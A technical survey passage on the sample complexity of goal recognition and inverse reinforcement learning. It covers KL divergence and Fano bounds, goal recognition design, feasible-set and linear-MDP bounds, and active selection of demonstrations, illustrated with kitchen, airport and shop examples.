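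### How many candidates, or how similar?

If the person in the kitchen heads for their goal only 55% of the time, we learn far less from watching them, even though there are still only two possible goals.

| | Right step 80% of the time | Right step 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence per step | 0.83 nats | 0.02 nats |
| Lead needed for at most 1% error | 4 steps | 23 steps |
| Average number of steps to reach that lead | 6.6 | about 225 |
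| Fixed sample for at most 1% error | 13 | about 540 |
| Fano's minimum for 1,000 candidates | 36 | about 1,350 |

The divergence falls by a factor of 41, and the counts rise by roughly the same factor. The sequential count rises a little less, by a factor of 34, because the less noisy helper overshot its threshold. It needed odds of 99 to 1 but could not stop until they reached 256 to 1. A helper whose odds change by a factor of only 11/9 per step can stop almost exactly at 99 to 1.

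Lengthening the list of candidates has a much smaller effect than lowering the rate C. In the example with 1,000 candidates, halving C would double the number of observations needed, while the list would have to grow to about 100 million candidates to do the same. A single look-alike increases the number far more. If two candidates call for different actions in only one state out of 100, with the same 80% noise, the observer still needs 6.6 informative observations on average, but only about one observation in 100 is informative. It therefore needs around 660 observations in total to choose between just two candidates.

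For a list that somebody could write down, the similarity between the two most alike candidates usually matters more than the number of candidates. N becomes important when the list contains every combination of some set of features. If an objective can include or ignore each of 20 features, there are about a million candidates. With 40 features there are about a trillion, which doubles ln N.

A large N also tends to produce similar candidates. When only two actions are available, two candidates can favour different actions in every state, as the kettle and the fridge do wherever the person stands between them. With three candidates, at least two must favour the same action in any given state.

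### Goals that look alike at first

Planning researchers have a measure of similarity that needs no probabilities. *Goal Recognition Design* (Keren, Gal and Karpas, 2014) defines the *worst-case distinctiveness* of an environment as the length of the longest sequence of actions that begins both an optimal path to one goal and an optimal path to another. This is the greatest number of steps an optimal actor can take before its goal becomes clear, so a low value is good for the observer.

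Their example is an airport hall with one entrance and two gates, for domestic and international flights. The hall can be drawn as a grid five tiles wide and five deep, with the entrance in the middle of the bottom row and the gates in the two top corners. Passengers can move up, left or right. Each gate is six steps away, four up and two to the side, and any order of those steps is optimal. A passenger who turns left at once reveals the gate, but one who walks straight up the middle reveals nothing for four steps and then has to turn. The worst-case distinctiveness is therefore 4.

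A single barrier blocking the step up from the entrance forces every passenger to turn left or right immediately. This reduces the number of steps a passenger can take without revealing their gate to 0, and both gates are still six steps away. Keren and colleagues looked for changes like this, which make goals easier to recognise without lengthening the shortest route to any of them. On four sets of benchmark problems with a 30-minute limit, their better search method found an improvement in 9% to 47% of cases, depending on the set.

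For more than two goals, the worst-case distinctiveness is provably the largest value for any pair. A tenth gate next to the domestic one could make the observer's task much harder, while a tenth gate by the entrance might make no difference. As with KL divergence, the closest pair of goals matters, and here N has no separate effect.

The worst case can be much larger than the average. If passengers choose at random whenever two steps are equally good, half of them turn at the first step, half of the rest at the second, and so on. The average number of uninformative steps is then 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16 ≈ 0.94, while the worst case is 4. *New metrics and algorithms for stochastic goal recognition design* introduced an *expected-case* version, which weights the possible goals by how likely they are.

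The 2014 definition also assumes that actors are optimal, that actions have certain outcomes, and that everyone can see everything. An actor that sometimes errs might take any path towards any goal, so no number of steps would identify its goal with certainty. *Goal Recognition Design for Non-Optimal Agents* (Keren et al., 2015) generalises the measure to actors that depart from the best path, deliberately or naively. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) goes further and allows any rule that maps a state and a time to an action, such as the rule followed by an actor whose patience changes over time. The measure then counts how many opening actions are the same for every goal. It still describes the environment before anyone has acted in it, and an observer of a noisy actor also needs probabilities.

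### Demonstrations that are only known to be correct

The calculations for noisy actors relied on knowing how probable each action is under each candidate. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, October 2025) drops this assumption. In its basic setting, a demonstrator answers a series of questions, always correctly. A question may have many correct answers, just as a programming task may have many working solutions. The observer has a finite list of N candidate rewards, each specifying which answers are correct for each question, but doesn't know how the demonstrator chooses among the correct answers.

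The observer aims to answer new questions as well as the demonstrator does. The usual approach is *maximum likelihood*, which chooses the policy that makes the recorded answers most probable. Developers fine-tune language models on example answers this way. Joshi and colleagues agree that it works well if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small known set. They object that this is a strong assumption, because it requires a model of how particular students write their solutions, when a model of what makes a solution correct would be enough.

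A short list of candidate rewards does not guarantee that maximum likelihood will work, even if the list has only two entries. Suppose every question has two possible answers, 0 and 1. Under the first candidate only 0 is correct, and under the second both are. If the first is true, the demonstrator always answers 0, which fits both candidates. A policy fitted by maximum likelihood will copy the recorded answers on questions it has seen, but on a new question it may answer 1, which is wrong.

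Assuming that the demonstrator picks evenly among the correct answers can fail just as badly. Suppose the true reward accepts 11 answers to a question and its rival accepts 10, with only one answer in common, and the demonstrator gives that answer every time. Each observation then has probability 1/10 under the rival and 1/11 under the true reward, so the fit favours the rival. The resulting policy picks evenly among the rival's 10 answers and is right one time in ten. More data only increase the rival's advantage in likelihood.

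Elimination does better, but it can be slow. The observer discards every candidate that a demonstration contradicts, then gives the answer that most of the remaining candidates accept. It isn't told whether its answer was right and sees only a correct one, which may contradict just one candidate. Joshi and colleagues prove that this rule makes at most N − 1 mistakes, and nearly N/2 for some lists of candidates.

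Their own method gives every candidate a starting weight of 1, and the observer chooses the answer accepted by the candidates with the greatest total weight. After seeing the demonstration, the observer sets the weight of every contradicted candidate to zero and doubles the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstration but not the observer's answer. With this rule, the observer makes at most log₂ N mistakes, which means at most nine for 1,000 candidates.

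The observer chose the answer whose accepting candidates had the most total weight, so the candidates that accept only the demonstration can't weigh more than those that accept only the observer's answer. Doubling the first group's weight therefore adds no more than setting the second group's to zero removes, and the total never rises above its starting value of N. The true candidate's weight never drops to zero, and it doubles whenever the observer makes a mistake. After M mistakes it is 2ᴹ, which can't exceed N.

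For questions drawn at random, Joshi and colleagues use this to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the gap between the observer's accuracy and the best possible after m demonstrations is at most proportional to (log N + log (1/δ))/m. An imperfect demonstrator adds a term that shrinks only as 1/√m, so reaching the demonstrator's level takes more demonstrations. Joshi and colleagues credit Syed and Schapire (2007) with a similar method, which they believe would give the slower 1/√m rate in this setting. Their own method learns faster from good demonstrators and needs only one pass through the data.

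The logarithm of N measures something different here. In the example with answers 0 and 1, the observer always answers 0, because 0 is correct under both candidates. It therefore makes no mistakes, but it also never learns whether 1 would have been correct. Joshi and colleagues state that recovering the reward from demonstrations alone is impossible in their setting, and that matching the demonstrator is easier. Someone who wants good answers can therefore use a weaker behaviour model than someone who wants to know the objective. Their results are theorems. A direct implementation has to store a weight for every candidate, so it is still unclear whether a practical version would improve on ordinary fine-tuning.

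### Steps along a single walk

The fixed-sample and sequential counts assumed that observations were independent and equally informative. Steps in a single trajectory often break this assumption, because each action determines where the actor makes the next choice. In the airport hall, a passenger who has started up the middle will probably be somewhere uninformative at the next step too. The kitchen avoids this problem because the person has the same 80% chance of a right step on every tile between the goals. The kitchen also has to be long enough, since a walk that starts two tiles from the kettle may end after two steps, before the thirteenth observation.

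Bayes' rule still gives the observer the correct belief at every step when the state changes, as long as the actor samples each action afresh from a fixed policy in each state. The number of steps the observer needs will vary with the route. Fano's minimum of 36 steps also still holds, because each new step adds at most 0.193 nats of information, even given all the earlier steps.

The more serious problem is an actor that doesn't make a fresh choice at each step, as when people decide on a route and then follow it. Suppose the person in the kitchen picks a direction, which is correct 80% of the time, and keeps to it for five steps before choosing again. Ten steps to the left then represent only two decisions, and the correct odds for the kettle are 4² = 16 to 1. A helper that treats the steps as independent will calculate 4¹⁰, or about a million to 1. Someone who wants the fridge would walk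 ten steps left one time in 25, but the helper would estimate about one time in ten million.

Delecki, Wray and colleagues (2024), in *Entropy-regularized Point-based Value Iteration*, used the product rule to infer which of several listed goals an actor was pursuing when the actor couldn't see everything. They describe it as an approximation whose key assumption is that the actor follows the policy computed for its goal. In one test, they generated 1,000 trajectories on a grid with two possible goals and showed the observer the first five steps of each. Policies designed to keep some randomness gave more accurate inferences than policies built around a single best plan. However, the simulated actors erred by taking a random action half of the time, with a new draw at each step, so the test didn't cover cases where one early mistake shapes the rest of the walk.

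A helper that suspects such habits can count walks instead of steps. If the person comes into the kitchen on 13 days and makes one new decision each time, the helper has 13 observations, however many tiles the person crosses. This only works if the person wants the same thing every day and the mistakes on different days are unrelated. The second condition fails if, for example, the person wrongly believes the kettle is on the right, because they will then go right every morning.

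## How many observations are needed when the candidates cannot be listed?

If the helper in the kitchen allows each tile to have any reward between −1 and 1, there are infinitely many candidates, and no number of observations can identify one exactly. The helper can only estimate the rewards to within some accuracy ε.

Rounding each tile's reward to one of 2/ε values makes the set of candidates finite. With S tiles there are (2/ε)^S candidates, and the logarithm of that number is S ln (2/ε). Ten tiles and ε = 0.1 give about ten trillion candidates but only 30 nats of uncertainty. The *dimension* of the class, which is the number of values that can vary independently, therefore takes the place of ln N. If the reward depends only on d features of a tile, such as its warmth and its distance from the window, the dimension is d, however many tiles there are.

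Neighbouring candidates are hard to tell apart because they predict almost the same behaviour. Suppose that β = ln 4 and that the true difference in value between the right and wrong steps is 1, so the person steps the right way 80% of the time. Under a candidate with a difference of 1.1, the figure would be 82%. The KL divergence between the two is only 0.0015 nats per step, less than 1/500 of that between the kettle and the fridge. For a candidate with a difference of 1.05, it is about a quarter of that. Halving ε therefore quadruples the number of observations needed, which is why most of the bounds below have ε² in the denominator.

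### What the theorems count

Papers on the sample complexity of IRL often differ in what the observer is trying to recover. In some, any reward that reproduces the actor's policy is enough, while others require the whole feasible reward set. An observer that plans to act in a new environment needs more than either.

Theorems also differ in what they count as a sample. Some count demonstrations from the actor, while others count *queries*, in which the observer picks a state and an action and sees which state comes next. Queries help because whether a step to the left was optimal depends on where a step to the right would have led, and a perfect actor never takes the worse step. Several of the best-known bounds assume that the observer already knows the actor's policy and count only data about the environment, so they can't be used to estimate how long the observer should watch the actor.

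### One reward that fits

Let S be the number of states and A the number of actions. If the actor is perfect, its action in each state must lead to states whose average value is at least as high as for any other action. This gives S(A − 1) linear inequalities in the S unknown rewards.

Komanduru and Honorio (2019), in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sort problems by the solutions of these inequalities. In some problems, only the zero reward satisfies them all. In others, nonzero rewards also do, but each leaves a tie between actions somewhere. No finite sample is enough for these problems, because even a tiny estimation error can break the tie the wrong way. In the remaining problems, some reward makes the actor's action strictly better than every alternative in every state, by at least a margin m when the absolute values of the rewards add up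 to 1.

For problems with a margin, their method estimates the transition probabilities and picks the smallest reward that satisfies every estimated inequality with room to spare. They prove that about S² log (SA)/m² observed transitions (n² log (nk)/m² with their n for S and k for A) are enough for this reward to work in the real environment with high probability. Their full theorem also divides this number by the smallest probability of reaching any given state in one step from the start. That probability is at most 1/S, since the S probabilities add up to 1, so the bound grows at least as fast as S³ when the observer can't choose where to start.

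In 2021, Komanduru and Honorio proved a lower bound of order S log S using S problems with two actions each. The actor always takes the first action, which leads to a uniformly random state. The other action is very slightly biased towards some states, with a different bias in each problem. They choose the biases so that each problem has a reward that makes the first action optimal in that problem and in none of the others. To find a reward that works, the observer has to identify which of the S problems it faces.

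Identifying the objective takes about ln S nats of information, where S is the number of states, and each transition provides at most about 3.4/S nats because the biases are so small. By Fano's inequality, an observer that sees no more than about 800 transitions in an environment with 1,000 states will be wrong at least half the time. With 2,000 states, the same is true up to about 1,800 transitions.

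The margin in these problems shrinks in proportion to S^(−3/2). With that margin, the 2019 upper bound becomes S⁵ log (SA), which is far above the lower bound. Komanduru and Honorio also tested five IRL methods on a problem with seven states and seven actions. Every method succeeded less than half the time when the number of samples was near or below the lower bound. For that problem, the lower bound is about 370 transitions, while the 2019 theorem guarantees success 95% of the time only after more than a billion.

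### The whole feasible set

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set the observer the harder task of estimating the feasible set. Their tasks last H steps, and the reward can be any number between −1 and 1 for each action in each state at each step. An estimated set is accurate to within ε if every reward in the true set has a neighbour in the estimated set, and the other way round, with no value differing by more than ε. To achieve this with probability 1 − δ, an observer needs, in the worst case, a number of queries of order

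H³SA (log (1/δ) + S) / ε².

There are HSA combinations of step, state and action to test. An error in the estimated probability of reaching a state affects everything the actor might collect from there on, which can be as much as H. The probabilities therefore have to be accurate to about ε/H, which takes about H²/ε² queries for each combination. (If the environment works in the same way at every step, the observer can pool its queries, and H³ becomes H².)

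The two terms in the brackets come from different sets of hard problems. For log (1/δ), Metelli and colleagues use about A problems in which the actor always takes the same action. Every action leads to each of two final states with equal probability, except for one that slightly favours one of the states and that the actor never takes. Because the actor never takes it, this action limits which rewards could explain the actor's behaviour, so the observer has to find out which action it is.

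The term S comes from a much larger family. Here the actor's action leads to each of S next states with equal probability, while each alternative makes half of them slightly more likely and the other half slightly less. There are 184,756 ways to choose the favoured half with 20 next states, and about 138 billion with 40, so doubling the number of states roughly doubles the logarithm, from 12 to 26 nats. Metelli and colleagues keep only patterns that differ from each other in many places, but the number of these still grows exponentially with S. Fano's inequality then gives a lower bound on the number of observations that grows with the logarithm of the number of patterns, and therefore in proportion to S.

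The table shows how much each bound grows when the number of states goes from 100 to 200, with two actions.

| Bound | Order | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| One fitting reward, upper bound | S² log (SA)/m² | 4.5 times, for a fixed margin |
| One fitting reward, lower bound | S log S | 2.3 times, for a shrinking margin |
| Feasible set, lower bound, δ = 1/32 | H³SA (log (1/δ) + S)/ε² | 3.8 times |
| Feasible set, lower bound, δ = 10⁻¹⁰⁰ | the same | 2.3 times |

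In the bound from Metelli and colleagues, doubling the number of states S doubles the number of queries when the allowed failure probability δ is very small, and quadruples it otherwise. With 100 states, δ must be extremely small for the number merely to double. Even when δ is one in a billion, doubling S multiplies the bound by 3.3.

They also prove that a simple strategy, querying every combination equally often, matches the lower bound up to logarithmic factors. The upper and lower bounds grow at similar rates but can differ greatly in size. For nine states, two actions, twelve steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 1/32, the lower bound is about 10,700 queries, and the upper bound for the simple strategy is about 2.9 billion.

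The task can get much harder if the reward can depend only on the state. Suppose the actor's action leads to the warm room slightly more than half the time, and the alternative leads there exactly half the time. If only the room matters, the warm room must be at least as good as the other one. But if the first probability is estimated at slightly below one half, the conclusion reverses, however small the error. When the action can have a reward of its own, a tiny bonus can make up the difference, so a small estimation error changes the feasible set only a little.

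### Too many states to visit

A driver or a helicopter pilot can be in far more states than anyone could query. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024), in *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?*, therefore study *linear MDPs*, in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities are linear in d known features. With this structure, ordinary reinforcement learning can succeed with a number of samples that does not depend on the number of states, S, but learning the feasible set still takes at least about S observations of the actor.

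*Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives a short proof, which can be illustrated with a shopper who visits S shops, each selling tea and coffee. The only feature is whether the drink is tea, so a reward is a single number θ, the value of tea compared with coffee. If the shopper buys tea in every shop, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If they buy coffee in one shop and tea in the rest, only θ = 0 fits, because a perfect actor would buy both only if it were indifferent. An observer who has seen the shopper buy tea in every shop but one therefore can't tell whether the feasible set is the whole range from 0 to 1 or only 0.

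If the observer already knew the actor's policy everywhere, on the order of H⁵d (d + log (1/δ))/ε² exploratory episodes would be enough, regardless of the number of states S. But the observer usually doesn't know the whole policy, and even a choice the actor makes once in a million times, such as having a cup of coffee, can change which rewards are in the feasible set.

Lazzati and colleagues replace membership of the set with a score. Let J\*(r) be the highest total that any actor could expect under a reward r, and J(r) the total that the observed actor can expect. The score is

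C(r) = J\*(r) − J(r),

which is how far the actor falls short if r is its objective. Every reward in the feasible set has a score of 0, and a higher score means a worse fit.

In their example, a person eats a muffin when they could have had cake or soup. The person's true rewards are 1 for the muffin, 0.99 for the cake and −1 for the soup. A candidate that gives the muffin 0.99 and the cake 1 has a score of 0.01, while one that gives the muffin −1, the cake −1 and the soup 1 has a score of 2. Neither is in the feasible set, although the first is nearly right. But the score doesn't solve the identifiability problem. A candidate that gives the muffin 0.99, the cake −1 and the soup 1 also scores 0.01, because a person who always eats the muffin never reveals how they feel about the other two.

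The observer can now test one reward at a time. It estimates J(r) from demonstrations and J\*(r) by exploring the environment and planning. If every estimated score is within ε of the true score, the observer can accept every reward with an estimated score of at most ε. The accepted rewards then include the whole feasible set and none with a true score above 2ε.

When the reward is linear in d features, the observer needs only the actor's average for each feature at each step, rather than the actor's behaviour in every state. In a linear MDP, the method needs about H³d log(1/δ)/ε² demonstrations and H⁵d(d + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes of exploration, ignoring logarithmic factors, and neither number depends on S.

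Without features, exploration takes about H³SA(S + log(1/δ))/ε² episodes, and Lazzati and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. If the observer has only a few rewards to test, the S inside the brackets disappears, so a short list of candidates reduces the exploration needed as well as the number of observations.

These are theorems without experiments, and Lazzati and colleagues describe the assumptions of linear MDPs as too strong for many real applications. *Reward Compatibility* also covers observers that cannot explore, for instance because they cannot risk a crash. They have to work from recorded data, and the number of samples they need grows in inverse proportion to the probability of the rarest situation in that data. If the actor visits some relevant state once in a thousand walks, that alone can multiply the number of samples needed by 1,000.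 So far this result covers only environments without linear structure, where the number of samples still depends on S.

### Actors that fall short

Most human demonstrators aren't perfect. The observer can allow for this by assuming that the demonstrator falls short of the best possible total reward by an amount between two known bounds, L and U. The feasible set then contains every reward for which the shortfall lies in that range. Lazzati and colleagues credit Poiani and colleagues (2024) with the case L = 0, for which the number of samples again grows with the number of states. If L is greater than 0, the feasible set excludes the zero reward, because nobody can fall short when every outcome is worth the same.

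Lazzati and colleagues prove that learning this set also takes at least S observations in a linear MDP, but an observer that accepts a small error may need fewer. Suppose there are 100 shops, the shopper is equally likely to be in any of them, and U is 0.05. If the shopper always buys tea, θ can be anything from −0.05 to 1. If they buy coffee in just one shop, the lower limit drops to −0.0505. An observer that needs perfect accuracy must therefore visit every shop, but one that needs an accuracy of only 0.01 does not. For a perfect shopper, the same coffee purchase shrank the set from the whole range between 0 and 1 to a single point.

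The scoring method needs the same order of exploration for imperfect actors as for perfect ones. But with a tolerance of U = 0.05, the observer can't rule out that someone who always buys tea slightly prefers coffee. If the demonstrator is worse than U allows, the true reward may not be in the set.

### Noisy actors and faster rates

For an entropy-regularised actor, Cao and colleagues' formula gives one compatible reward for each choice of the values V. In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) choose, by convention, the compatible reward whose square is smallest on average over the situations the actor visits. Two observers with the same data will then get the same answer, but it may not be the actor's real reward.

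The observer sees one long walk of n steps. It fits a policy to the observed actions, then computes the reward from the logarithms of the policy's probabilities. If the policy belongs to a class with D parameters, the squared error in the reward falls roughly as Dτ/n. Here τ is the *mixing time*, which is about how many steps it takes for the actor's position to stop depending on where it started. A walk of n steps is therefore worth about n/τ independent observations. The result assumes that the observer knows γ, λ and the transition probabilities, and that every action has at least some minimum probability. If the observer also has to learn the transitions, its approximations add further errors.

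More observations are needed if no fixed number of parameters can describe the action values. Suppose the state is a point in d dimensions and the action values can be any functions of smoothness q, which is roughly the number of times they can be differentiated. The squared error then falls as n^(−2q/(2q+d)), up to logarithmic factors, and Belomestny and colleagues prove a lower bound with the same exponent. Halving the unsquared error takes 2^(2 + d/q) times as many observations, so the dimension now appears in the exponent rather than as a factor. For q = 2, that is 8 times as many observations in two dimensions and 128 times as many in ten, compared with 4 times for a fixed number of parameters.

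Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour improved the rate for rewards that are linear in known features in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). Their method picks the reward that minimises the demonstrations' shortfall from the best possible total, counting the bonus for unpredictability. This shortfall is essentially Lazzati and colleagues' score for a noisy actor. It also equals λ times the KL divergence between the actor's trajectories and those that the candidate reward predicts.

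A single step in the kitchen shows the connection. If the person wanted the fridge, a step to the right would be worth 1 more than a step to the left, and they would step right 80% of the time. Someone who steps right only 20% of the time collects 0.6 less on average but gets the same bonus for unpredictability. Since β = 1.39, λ is 0.72. Dividing the loss by λ gives 0.6/0.72 = 0.83 nats, which is the divergence between the kettle and the fridge.

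Earlier error bounds for such methods shrank as 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the KL divergence shrinks as 1/n, so reducing it to a tenth takes 10 times as many demonstrations instead of 100. The squared error in the feature weights also falls as 1/n, so halving the error takes four times as many demonstrations. They also prove that no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate when the environment is deterministic and the true reward is in the class.

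The observer must know the environment, and the demonstrations must be independent. The actor does not have to visit every state. The true reward can also lie outside the class, but then the guarantee compares the result only with the best reward in the class. In a deterministic environment, the method gives the same answer as maximum likelihood. In a random environment, maximum likelihood can get stuck at a local optimum, while this method's optimization problem is still convex.

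### Using the reward somewhere new

If an observer knew every reward to within ε, its estimate of any policy's total reward over H steps would be off by at most Hε. The policy it thought best would therefore fall at most 2Hε short of the true best, even if the transition probabilities changed.

None of the results above gives the observer this. An accurate feasible set contains a reward close to the true one, but the observer doesn't know which member it is. Belomestny and colleagues' reward is unique only by convention. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure errors in the weights by how much they affect behaviour in the original environment, so an error that leaves behaviour unchanged counts as zero. The difference between R and R′ in the three-tile kitchen is such an error, and it becomes serious when somebody puts a chair in the way. In 2024, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour had given a guarantee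 for recovering the weights, but it assumed that the demonstrations cover the whole state space.

Watching the actor in a second environment can remove the ambiguity, but how many observations that takes depends on how different the two environments are. Suppose the observer of the three-tile kitchen knows that the reward is R plus a shaping term, but not the potential x at the table, which is 0 for R and 4 for R′. At γ = ½ the actor's choices reveal nothing about x. At any other discount factor g, as long as the actor still heads for the kettle, stepping right at the door is better than walking into the wall by

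(1 − g) (g + x (½ − g)).

At g = 0.25 this preference changes by 0.19 for each unit of x, and at g = 0.45 by only 0.03. An error in the measured preference therefore produces an error in x about 5 times as large at g = 0.25 and 36 times as large at g = 0.45. The number of observations needed grows with the square of the accuracy required, so the observer needs roughly 46 times as many at g = 0.45 to estimate x equally accurately.

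## What reduces the number of observations needed?

An observer can often reduce the number of observations needed by choosing the actor's task, its starting point or when to watch, though the observer can't set the actor's discount factor. Better prior knowledge also helps, because the observer then has less to infer from the behaviour.

### Setting the tasks

Amin and colleagues split the actor's reward into an intrinsic part θ and a known task reward R. They also worked out how much an observer gains by choosing R. Each state's θ lies between −1 and 1, with the reference state fixed at 0, and the observer wants to know every θ to within ε.

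The method uses the same environment throughout. In any state but the reference state, the actor can stay forever or move to the reference state and remain there. A perfect actor stays if θ + R is positive and leaves if it is negative, so its choice shows whether θ is above or below −R.

Suppose θ is 0.3 for a warm room. With R = 0 the actor stays, so θ must be between 0 and 1. The observer then sets a penalty of 0.5 for staying, and the actor leaves, so θ is between 0 and 0.5. With a penalty of 0.25 the actor stays, and with 0.375 it leaves, so θ is between 0.25 and 0.375. Each task halves the range. After seven tasks, the midpoint of the range is within 0.008 of θ. Estimating θ to within ε takes about log₂(1/ε) tasks.

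Each demonstration in this setting shows the actor's whole policy, so the observer can run the same search in every state at once, using a separate penalty for each state. The number of demonstrations needed therefore doesn't depend on the number of states, although the number of individual choices observed does. Seven demonstrations over 100 states, for example, contain 700 choices.

Binary search also needs a perfect actor. The observer always sets the charge at the point where it thinks the actor is indifferent, and a Boltzmann-rational actor chooses almost at random there. Suppose β = ln 4, as in the kitchen, and staying is worth θ + R more than leaving. Even with ideal charges, estimating one room's θ with a standard error of 0.01 then takes about 20,800 choices instead of seven. Halving the error quadruples the number of choices, so that number no longer grows logarithmically with precision,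 although well-chosen charges still require fewer choices than badly chosen ones.

### When somebody else sets the tasks

Amin and colleagues also let an adversary choose the tasks, so their guarantee covers any sequence of tasks. For each task, the observer proposes a policy. If the policy falls short of the best one by more than ε, it counts as a mistake and the person demonstrates the right behaviour. The observer tries to make few mistakes, which is easier than learning θ. If the adversary kept repeating one task, the observer would learn very little about θ, but it could copy the first demonstration and make no more mistakes.

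Let θ be the list of d unknown rewards, so that every possible θ is a point in d-dimensional space. Let x be the share of time a policy spends in each state, with later time counting for less. The policy's total reward is then (θ + R) · x, the sum of the states' rewards weighted by those shares. The observer keeps an ellipsoid that contains the true θ and picks the policy that would be best if θ were at the ellipsoid's centre c.

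Suppose the observer picks x, and the person corrects it with x\*. Under the true reward, x\* is better by more than ε. Under c it is no better, or the observer would have picked it. Subtracting one statement from the other gives

(θ − c) · (x\* − x) > ε.

The true reward therefore lies on a known side of a flat cut through the ellipsoid's centre, and the observer can discard the other half. The observer then finds the smallest ellipsoid containing the remaining half, whose volume is at most e^(−1/(2(d+1))) times the previous volume. In ten dimensions (d = 10), each mistake shrinks the volume by at least 4.4%.

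This can't go on forever, because a small region around the truth always survives. The true reward is on the right side of the cut by a margin of ε, and the entries of x\* − x add up to at most 2 in absolute value. Any reward that the cut removes must therefore differ from the true one by at least ε/2 in some state. The first ellipsoid is a ball of radius √d, and the surviving region always contains a ball of radius ε/4. Comparing the two volumes limits the number of mistakes M:

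M ≤ 2d(d + 1) ln (4√d/ε).

The limit on mistakes is of order d² log(d/ε), where d is the number of unknown rewards. With ε = 0.1, the limit is about 1,065 mistakes for ten unknown rewards and about 4,360 for twenty.

Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force on the order of d log (1/ε) mistakes. The adversary draws each reward at random between −1 and 1, then asks about one state at a time, setting R so that staying and leaving are equally likely to be right given what the observer knows. The observer errs half the time, and the range of possible values for that state's reward halves either way. One pass through the states causes d/2 mistakes on average, and the adversary can make about log₂ (1/ε) passes. For ten rewards and ε = 0.1, this is about 17 mistakes, which leaves a wide gap between the two bounds.

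These are the same questions as in the binary search, but the observer gets them one state at a time and has to guess each answer before seeing it.

If the person demonstrates single walks instead of whole policies, the upper bound grows by a further factor of roughly 1/ε². The observer then collects a batch of corrections before each cut to average out chance events. The person also has to start each demonstration in the state where the observer went wrong, because a walk from the usual starting point might never reach that state.

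In the case between these two, the observer can set the task rewards but can't change the environment. Accuracy then depends on how much the available policies differ. If every policy spends the same share of its time in some group of states, the observer can't learn what that group is worth compared with the others, whatever task rewards it sets.

### Choosing the most informative demonstration

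A Bayesian observer can choose tasks without a special environment. For each task or starting point ξ that it could set, it calculates the *expected information gain*,

EIG(ξ) = E [ln P(τ | R, ξ) − ln P(τ | ξ)],

where τ is the demonstration it would see. The average runs over rewards drawn from its current belief and over the demonstrations that those rewards would produce. This is the mutual information between the reward and the next demonstration, so the observer picks the task that should remove the most uncertainty. In practice it samples some rewards, simulates an actor for each, and averages the results.

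In the kitchen, the person's first step gives the helper an average of 0.193 nats of information about their goal. If the person steps left, the odds for the kettle rise to 4 to 1, and the next step gives an average of only 0.126 nats. Now suppose the helper could instead watch the person in a locked pantry, where they pace left and right at random whatever their goal. Steps there are harder to predict, because left and right are equally likely, while in the kitchen the helper gives another step towards the kettle a 68% chance. A helper that watched wherever it was least sure of the next action would therefore choose the pantry, where steps give no information about the goal.

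A 2023 method made this mistake in tests reported in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024). The observer had to learn how much an actor dislikes mud, water and lava on a 6 × 6 grid, and could choose the tile where each demonstration began. One corner was a "jail" that the actor could never leave. All actions there had the same result, so the actor chose at random. The 2023 method looked for demonstrations with the least predictable actions, so it started every demonstration in the jail.

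Choosing by expected information gain left less uncertainty and led to better policies than choosing at random, both on this grid and on a 7 × 7 grid where every tile had its own reward. Bajgar and colleagues also found that the observer learned more from one demonstration than from one action, but more from eight or nine actions in separately chosen states than from a single demonstration of that length. Which is better depends on what the person finds easier. Driving for a minute in a simulator may be easier than saying what one would do in nine unrelated snapshots. The grids were small, and the simulated actors followed the Boltzmann model that the observer assumed, so the results are evidence about the selection rule but provide little evidence about human demonstrators.

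Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to inferring a reward that can be used in a new environment. Their observer chooses where an entropy-regularised actor will perform next from a fixed list of environments with different transition probabilities. It first cycles through the list to get a rough estimate of the reward. After that, it picks the environment from which it would learn most about whatever the earlier demonstrations left uncertain.

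They prove that after this warm-up, the learned reward's worst shortfall across the list of environments shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. The rate depends on how many independent aspects of the reward the environments can reveal, and the length of the list affects only the warm-up. An observer that cycled through 100 environments, only one of them informative, would waste 99 of every 100 demonstrations. For an environment that isn't on the list, any aspect of the reward that matters there but doesn't affect behaviour in any listed environment adds an error that more demonstrations can't remove.

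In one set of experiments, the observer saw 100 demonstrations in total, chosen from ten random environments, and then applied the inferred reward in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst shortfall, multiplied by 100.

| How the observer chose environments | All ten about equally different | Some similar, some very different |
|---|---|---|
| By information gain, no warm-up | 2.9 | 12.6 |
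| By information gain, after a warm-up | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| In rotation | 3.2 | 19.6 |
| One environment throughout | 18.2 | 24.4 |

Most of the gain in the first column comes from seeing more than one environment, and rotating through the environments does nearly as well there as selecting them carefully. Careful selection helps when some of the ten environments reveal more about the reward than others, but gives no advantage if they all reveal the same things.

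The largest saving came from a set of 100 random mazes, where selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to match what rotation achieved with 100. The version the theorem covers, which has a warm-up, caught up after about 60. Villin and colleagues conclude that their warm-up is too cautious. The observer often chose unsolvable mazes. An actor that can't reach any goal wanders evenly over the tiles it can reach, which shows that it values those tiles equally.

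### When looking has a price

So far we have assumed that the observer only has to wait for demonstrations. But a household robot that has to clean the bathroom and also open the right door for someone can't watch that person all day. *Active Goal Recognition* (Amato and Baisero, 2019) treats looking as one of the observer's possible actions, so the observer has to plan when to look along with its other actions.

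In the main example, an actor walks down a corridor with 21 doors to one chosen at random and waits there for the observer to open it. At each step the observer can work, look at the actor, or open a door. Working earns a reward of 10, and looking loses 2. Opening the right door when the actor is standing at it earns 100, and any other attempt to open a door loses 100. Since the observer can't work while it looks, each look leaves it 12 worse off than working would.

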